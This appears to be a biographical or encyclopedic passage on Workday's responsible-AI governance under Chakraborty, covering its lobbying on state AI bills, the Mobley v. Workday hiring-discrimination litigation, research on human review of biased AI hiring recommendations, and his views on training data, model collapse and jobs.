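### How Workday reviews its own AI

According to *How Workday has built a governance regime for Responsible AI* (2024), a guest post by Workday on the website of the British trade association techUK, a product manager planning a new AI feature first answers a series of questions about it. The answers determine how sensitive the feature is and which of the company's guidelines apply. Every AI feature needs human review of its output and a fact sheet telling customers how Workday developed and assessed it. Depending on the use, the team may also have to address bias, make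 the results explainable or monitor the feature after release. The guidelines draw on the NIST framework.

Chandler Morse, Workday's head of corporate affairs, explained this risk-based approach in a Workday podcast. If Netflix wrongly guesses that he likes *Downton Abbey*, the mistake does little harm, but a wrong result in a hiring process can keep someone from getting a job. Workday therefore tests that kind of product more heavily.

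Kelly Trindel, Workday's chief responsible AI officer, runs the review team. She told UNLEASH in 2023 that "high risk doesn't mean we aren't supposed to develop it", only that such a product needs more care. She reported to the chief compliance officer rather than to Chakraborty, who led the product side, so he could not overrule her as her manager. This is sensible because people with a release date to meet have a reason to play down risks.

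The programme is still self-regulation, since the first sorting relies on answers from product managers. The advisory board that approves changes to the programme also consists entirely of Workday executives, including the general counsel, who chairs it, and the chief technology officer. The techUK post describes the procedure but gives no example of a product that the reviewers stopped. UNLEASH did report outside praise from Dympna O'Sullivan of Technological University Dublin, who called Workday a global leader in responsible AI. Morse has since named her university as a partner in research that Workday is supporting in Ireland.

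Trindel also made the distinction between developer and deployer that Workday uses in its lobbying. For example, Workday has no direct contact with a customer's staff, so the employer has to ask them for consent to use their data. Few people object to dividing the work this way, but people disagree about who is responsible for the result when a developer's tool influences a deployer's decision.

### Workday's model bill

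Workday has lobbied on AI since well before ChatGPT. Its federal lobbying record includes AI bills from 2017 and 2018, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Workday, Inc*. Its work in the states attracted more criticism. For an early 2024 investigation in The Record, *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, Suzanne Smalley obtained a model bill that Workday had marked confidential. She found very similar language in bills introduced that January and February in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

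Two legislators confirmed the contact. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative, had worked with Workday and other technology companies and wanted to spare businesses conflicting state rules. Workday told The Record that it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. Maroney ran a working group of legislators from many states, so wording could also have spread without Workday's help.

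The most disputed phrase limited the rules to software designed or modified to be "the controlling factor" in an important decision. Suppose a program ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50. The employer could argue that the program isn't the controlling factor because the recruiter makes every final choice, even though the ranking ruled out the other 950 applicants.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another such group, pointed out that an employer claiming the exemption might not even have to tell workers about the software. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that workers would have no right to sue.

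Workday replied that the law should distinguish between decisions that AI controls and those in which an informed person uses AI's suggestions, stays in charge and answers for the outcome. It favoured impact assessments, in which a company examines the risks of its own system, over independent audits, and called the assessments a "tried and tested tool". It added that the California bill would put the state attorney general and the Civil Rights Department in charge of compliance. Scherer answered that a company assessing itself has a conflict of interest, and critics doubted that state offices had the staff or expertise to police every workplace.

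Workday's argument for a threshold has merit, because a law without one could cover a recruiter's spreadsheet. But combined with the other terms, this threshold would let the company that gains from an exemption decide whether it qualifies, and neither an outside auditor nor a rejected applicant could easily challenge the decision.

Workday's support was also conditional. The company helped develop the California bill, AB 2930, and its sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, quoted Morse when she announced it. Pluribus News reported that after later amendments, Workday moved from "endorse" to "support if amended". Morse called the outcome disappointing.

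On the podcast Morse said his team regularly drafts model bills, shows officials what Workday already does and tells them which proposals won't work at scale. He said his team's influence had been "a little bit stronger" than he expected. Officials need that kind of knowledge, because a rule doesn't protect anyone if companies can't follow it. But officials may struggle to tell an unworkable rule from an expensive one. Workday seems to have wanted regulation, in a form that its existing programme could meet.

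Morse's team also drafted bills on labour-market data and skills-based hiring. Both matched the workforce advice in NAIAC's first report, though there is no evidence that Chakraborty was responsible for including it. The Record names Morse and a colleague, Jarrell Cook, as the company's lobbyists on AI and does not mention Chakraborty.

### Mobley v. Workday

Rules about disclosure and assessment don't settle who is liable when software discriminates. One person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* argued that transparency achieves little without liability, because the applicant still loses the job and has no recourse. A federal court in California has been considering the question of liability since 21 February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday. Six days later, the company announced Chakraborty's promotion to co-president.

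Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. The requirements for one job at Hewlett Packard matched the contract work he was already doing there. Another employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which he takes as a sign that no person had read his application.

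Mobley's main claim is disparate impact, which means a hiring practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, even when nobody intended it. A plaintiff must identify the practice, show the disparity and prove that the practice caused it. Mobley is challenging screening by Workday's algorithms, which he says learned from biased data.

Workday argued that it sells software and that employers do the hiring. The federal discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. According to the National Law Review, it did not find candidates for employers and denied carrying out any of employers' traditional functions. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission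 (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, then filed a brief supporting Mobley.

Lin let the amended case go ahead on 12 July 2024 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She noted that the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and that appeals courts elsewhere had held that a third party becomes an agent when an employer hands it a traditional function such as hiring. She reasoned that rejecting applicants or moving them forward is part of hiring, and that the law makes no exception for a contractor that does it with software. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated this work to its tools.

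She limited the principle with an example. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent, because the software plays no part in the choice. Workday's tools allegedly did, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know. Lin concluded that without liability for agents, nobody would be liable for the discrimination.

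Judge Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had intentionally discriminated. She ruled that a vendor can be liable as an agent, but she did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

The case grew on 16 May 2025, when Lin preliminarily approved a collective action alleging age discrimination, which other applicants can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits it to people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI must also have either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

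Workday argued that it did not recommend anyone and that customers could switch its AI features off. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" could count as a refusal to recommend. She answered the second argument by limiting the group to people the AI had assessed. Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, but Lin did not accept the number of possible victims as a reason not to notify them. The approval required only plausible allegations, and its direct effect was to let the plaintiffs send out notices.

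Workday next argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). In July, the company failed to get permission for an immediate appeal (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

Workday also told HR Dive that its recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That would matter more in a case about intentional discrimination, because a system that is not given an applicant's age can still disadvantage older people if it relies on information related to age, such as a graduation year.

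By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said it had seen no evidence that its AI had assessed the great majority of those who joined, and that each customer configured the features differently.

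Workday's most serious point concerns proof. Disparate impact requires evidence of both a disparity and its cause, but the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained none, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also noted that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This shows that people were also rejected without the AI, but showing whether the AI made rejection more likely for older applicants would require comparing rates. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

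### The defence beside his public standard

Lin did not mention Chakraborty in either of her two orders, and no source reports that he directed Workday's defence. His successor started two months before Lin approved the age group.

His standard and the company's defence can both be right, because a software company can owe its customers safeguards without being legally liable for whom they hire. Similarly, a carmaker has to fit good brakes and warn drivers about defects, but it isn't liable for every crash. Chakraborty spoke about safeguards and never said that vendors should pay for discriminatory outcomes.

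Chakraborty's statements are less consistent with Workday's claim that it had no part in the decisions. A vendor needs to provide guardrails because its product influences how people are treated, which is why spreadsheet makers aren't asked for them. Workday could accept that its scores influence recruiters and still argue that the recruiters are responsible, which would be consistent with what he said.

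The auditing he calls for would require vendors to let people see where and how AI is in use, so someone should be able to establish whether it scored a particular applicant. At the 2025 hearing, Workday acknowledged that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, find a Candidate Skills Match score. But its contracts normally bar it from looking at applicants' personal data without a court order. Workday can therefore give employers the means to audit, but employers control much of the information about results.

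In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it, Law360 reported. Privilege can encourage a company to test its products candidly, since its opponents won't see the results, but it also prevents the applicants suing Workday from using those tests to find out whether its safeguards work. Keeping such tests secret is compatible with Chakraborty's request for tools that help people use AI correctly, but it is harder to reconcile with Workday's principle of always being transparent.

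California has meanwhile given vendors' duties more legal force. Its employment rules on automated decisions, in effect since 1 October 2025, call for anti-bias testing or similar efforts and for records to be kept for four years. They also recognise that a vendor can be liable as an agent, according to Cooley's *How Employers Should Reshape AI Use as Laws Evolve* (2025). On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed the claims under California's own discrimination law to proceed. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability, as the employment lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. If the plaintiffs prove their case, Workday will be directly liable for what it did on employers' behalf, whether or not any employer is also liable.

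## His views on human oversight, training data and the effect of AI on jobs

Workday's defence in *Mobley v. Workday* is that employers, not its software, make the hiring decisions. Chakraborty held a related view, that people should stay in charge of AI. He also argued that models trained on known company data are safer than models trained on the open web, and that AI should relieve workers of their dullest tasks. Most of his statements on these subjects date from late 2023, and researchers have since tested some of the assumptions behind them.

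### People at the centre of decisions

In his keynote at Workday's Barcelona conference in November 2023, Chakraborty said people should be at the centre of generative AI and "in the driver's seat". The fullest account of the speech is an article that Workday paid TechCentral, a South African technology site, to publish. The article doesn't include any explanation from him of how a person would keep control of a particular decision.

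Josh Lannin, a Workday vice president, was more practical in the company's podcast *Reshaping Work with AI, Skills, and Responsible Innovation*. A colour or graphic marks each suggestion that comes from AI, and the user can accept, change or ignore it. Lannin didn't want people to overlook these markers the way they scroll past website terms of service without reading them. With the tools Workday demonstrated in Barcelona, the user also checked the result by hand at the end, according to Techzine's *Workday opts for business-safe AI* (2023).

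This works well for a job description, because a manager who knows the job can read the draft in a minute and spot a mistake. It is harder with a hiring recommendation, because the reviewer has no correct answer to compare it with and a biased choice can look reasonable on its own.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested in *No Thoughts Just AI* what reviewers do with biased recommendations. They analysed 1,526 decisions, covering 16 occupations, by 528 of the people they recruited online in the United States. Each participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers discarded decisions that included the unqualified candidate, so every remaining decision favoured one group.

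Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs. For well-paid jobs, participants choosing without AI favoured white candidates 49% of the time. When a moderately biased AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. They favoured white candidates 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates.

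Scepticism about the AI's recommendations gave participants limited protection against its bias. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, severe bias towards non-white candidates for well-paid jobs still cut the likelihood of favouring white candidates by about 45 percentage points. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, but this result is tentative because none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

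As in Workday's design, these participants knew the suggestions came from AI and were free to ignore them. But most were not professional recruiters, and nobody got or lost a job as a result.

Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could consult or skip this list, and could search the CV database either way. Kaya and Bogers divided the percentage of women in the database who were selected by the percentage of men who were. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.7 means that if 10% of the men were selected, 7% of the women were.

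| How candidates were chosen | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top AI recommendations, with no human review | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who consulted the list, all candidates contacted | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates taken from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Human review made the AI's list fairer, but the candidates recruiters took from it were still less balanced than those they found without it. The results were best when recruiters searched beyond the list. Recruiters chose when to consult the AI, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of job involved. The study also counts whom recruiters contacted, because Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired.

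The Danish recruiters had several advantages over Wilson's participants. Jobindex hid names and photographs from them, they viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy on average, and they could find people the AI had missed. A reviewer who sees only the AI's shortlist can't pick a good candidate the AI left out.

Even a careful reviewer needs information about many decisions to detect bias, because each shortlist may be defensible on its own. An employer can find a pattern of bias by comparing selection rates across hundreds of applications, so Chakraborty's call for auditing tools is an important supplement to his call for human control. Wilson and colleagues also want to keep people in the process, but they conclude that human review, as employers now use it, will not prevent AI bias in screening.

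### Company data and "enterprise LLMs"

In Barcelona, Chakraborty based his case for Workday's AI on its training data. He said that large language models (LLMs) like the one behind ChatGPT learn from text scraped from the internet, and that outsiders don't fully know what went into them. Workday used what he called "enterprise LLMs", trained on data that already had privacy and security controls and whose source and owner Workday knew. He told CIO that Workday preferred its customers' high-quality data to "reading a bunch of chat groups on the internet".

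He also relied on "grounding", or giving a model trusted records to base its answer on. A grounded system asked about an employee's remaining holiday looks up the balance instead of producing a plausible number. UNLEASH presented his remark that "there's no place for hallucinations" (false output that a model presents as fact) as a comment on AI in personnel work generally. In TechCentral's longer version, he was talking about payroll, where a nearly correct answer is still wrong, and he then made the same point about company accounts.

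Knowing where data comes from helps a company respect privacy and copyright, but it does much less to prevent hallucinations. As Chakraborty explained, an LLM predicts what is most likely to come next, and a likely answer can be false even if every training record was accurate.

*Position*, a paper on AI in business software by Singh, Bastos and Mulang, proposes using the language model as an interface and keeping knowledge and calculation in separate components. In payroll, the model could interpret an employee's question while a conventional program calculated the pay. In spring 2026, Workday similarly described its agents as a combination of AI reasoning and "deterministic systems", which apply fixed rules and give the same result each time. Hallucinations remain a problem, though, and Workday's researchers have been working on how to keep them out of an agent's long-term memory.

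The evidence on bias gives his preference mixed support. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) reported that some models discriminated significantly in simulated screening, especially against Black men. Tech Policy Lab, a University of Washington research group, quotes Wilson as saying that nobody had tuned those models on data from the field, and that general social biases appeared even for jobs not usually associated with white people or men. This gives some support to Chakraborty's view that general models reproduce the internet's faults.

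But employment records also have faults. Jobindex trained its recommender on candidates' responses to jobs that its recruiters had sent them, and the unreviewed recommendations were less fair to women than the recruiters' choices. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned old biases from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

Deleting gender or race from the data doesn't necessarily solve this. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research showing that hiring tools can still disadvantage a group, and that vendors often lack evidence for their claims of reduced bias. A company that knows exactly where its records came from can still train a model that repeats unfair decisions.

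### Outside models and model collapse

Workday has used models that were not built only from its own data. In 2024 it wrote that it generally used smaller models "distilled" from larger ones. A distilled model learns to imitate a larger one, so it can also pick up the larger model's faults.

Workday was explicit about using outside models by 2026, after Chakraborty had retired. In May 2026 it announced that Google's Gemini would become the default model for at least part of Sana, the AI assistant it had acquired the previous November (Workday, *Press Releases*). In October its chief executive, Aneel Bhusri, summed up the policy as "the right model for the right job" (Whiting, 2026, *Workday Launches AI Agent Deluge, Acquires Agentic Identity Startup*).

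Workday still argues that general models are not enough. Gerrit Kazmaier, Chakraborty's successor, said in an August announcement from Workday (2026) that "off-the-shelf models simply cannot solve" companies' problems with privacy, auditing and accuracy. Chakraborty's argument about the records and controls around a model has lasted best. His sharp division between enterprise and internet-trained models fits Workday's current products less well.

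He also worried about web data because of "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output quickly become less effective. He warned of this at the Barcelona conference, The CFO reported. A model tends to reproduce common patterns better than rare ones. If the next model is trained on that output, its training data contains fewer unusual cases and includes the earlier model's mistakes, and the losses can build up over several generations.

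Later research gives the warning some support. *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob, Feng, Subramonian and Kempe, analyses the problem mathematically. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Deep Dive*, a vendor's summary, the paper found that adding more data can stop improving a model if as little as 1% of its training data is synthetic. AI-generated text is also common online. In 2025, Ahrefs analysed 900,000 English-language web pages and classed 2.5% as purely AI-generated and 71.7% as a mixture of human and AI writing, according to ITPro's *What is model collapse*.

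General models have kept improving even as this material has spread. Developers can filter what they collect, and distillation shows that deliberately training on another model's output can be useful. The main danger is training on such output without selecting or checking it.

In his Barcelona keynote, Chakraborty promoted AI that would write job descriptions and knowledge-base articles, and many applicants now write their CVs with chatbots. Unless Workday and its customers record which text came from AI, their own data will gradually develop the same problem he identified on the web.

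### Drudgery, jobs and the move to autopilots

Chakraborty told CIO that Workday designed AI "to augment people and help them realize their potential". As an example of drudgery, he described an employee who has to look in 20 places for information, some of it out of date, when AI could put it together. In Barcelona he gave another example, summarising customer contracts. Techzine reported that he expected workers to want these tools and compared ChatGPT to the mobile phone, which an earlier generation had expected to use at work.

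These claims about tasks are plausible, but the effect on jobs depends on how employers use the time they save. Wilson and colleagues cite figures published by the vendor HireVue, in which a company reported cutting its hiring time by 90% and saving more than £1 million with AI screening. If screening falls from 20 hours a week to two, a recruiter can spend the other 18 talking to candidates, or the employer can manage with fewer recruiters. Chakraborty described the first outcome but said little about the second.

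Worker representatives have worried about power as well as job losses. Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, who sat with him on NAIAC's workforce group, joined the call for new protections for people hired, fired or monitored by algorithms. AI can reduce a manager's paperwork while subjecting the manager's staff to closer surveillance.

Bhusri has been more open than Chakraborty was about AI replacing workers. In October 2026 he said he worried that AI would replace low-cost jobs, especially outsourced ones, although he also thought it should augment people, according to Rediff's *Workday CEO Warns AI Will Overtake Low-Cost, Outsourced Jobs* (2026). This is a forecast from someone who sells the technology. Measuring the effect would require data on employment, pay and hours at companies that adopted AI. Workday laid off staff before Carl Eschenbach left as chief executive in February 2026, but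 layoffs alone don't show that AI replaced anyone.

At its conference in October 2026, Workday introduced "autopilots", AI agents that run continuously in the background and handle routine work in hiring, payroll, accounting and compliance. Whiting reports that they follow each company's policies, permissions and approvals. One agent monitors the queue of applicants for a job and gives recruiters information about the applicants' qualifications. Workday promised that employees would remain "firmly in control". Hindustan Times' *Everything AI does must have the right guardrails* (2026) reported that the company warned against giving agents unchecked authority.

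Autopilots change what human oversight involves. Lannin had called AI "your co-pilot, not your replacement", and described a user dealing with each suggestion as it appeared. A background agent can complete many steps before anyone checks them. In its guide for administrators, Workday (2026) distinguishes agents that act for a particular worker, using that worker's permissions, from agents that act as themselves, using their own permissions. Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but it can still make a bad decision within those limits.

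Researchers call the older arrangement "human in the loop" and the newer one "human on the loop", in which a person supervises and intervenes only when necessary. The newer arrangement may suit routine payroll checks, where a fixed rule can catch many errors. It is riskier in hiring, given how closely Wilson's participants followed biased advice even when they reviewed every candidate. Chakraborty left Workday before it launched the autopilots, and there is no evidence that he planned or endorsed them.

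### The range of risks he has discussed

Chakraborty has warned publicly about harms that AI can cause in ordinary use. In Barcelona he listed bias, false output, misinformation, cyberattacks and the environmental cost of computing, and UNLEASH also reported his concern about intellectual property. He repeatedly raises privacy, security and accountability when discussing company data. He said that attempts to deal with the risks of internet-trained models had so far fallen short.

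The CFO quotes Chakraborty calling AI "probably as close to a generalised problem solver as human beings have ever invented". But his remarks in these articles and his signed statement for NAIAC don't mention AI causing a catastrophe or escaping human control, and the committee made its statement on existential risk collectively. In the UNLEASH article, the academic Dympna O'Sullivan, not Chakraborty, advised ignoring "scaremongering" about existential risk.
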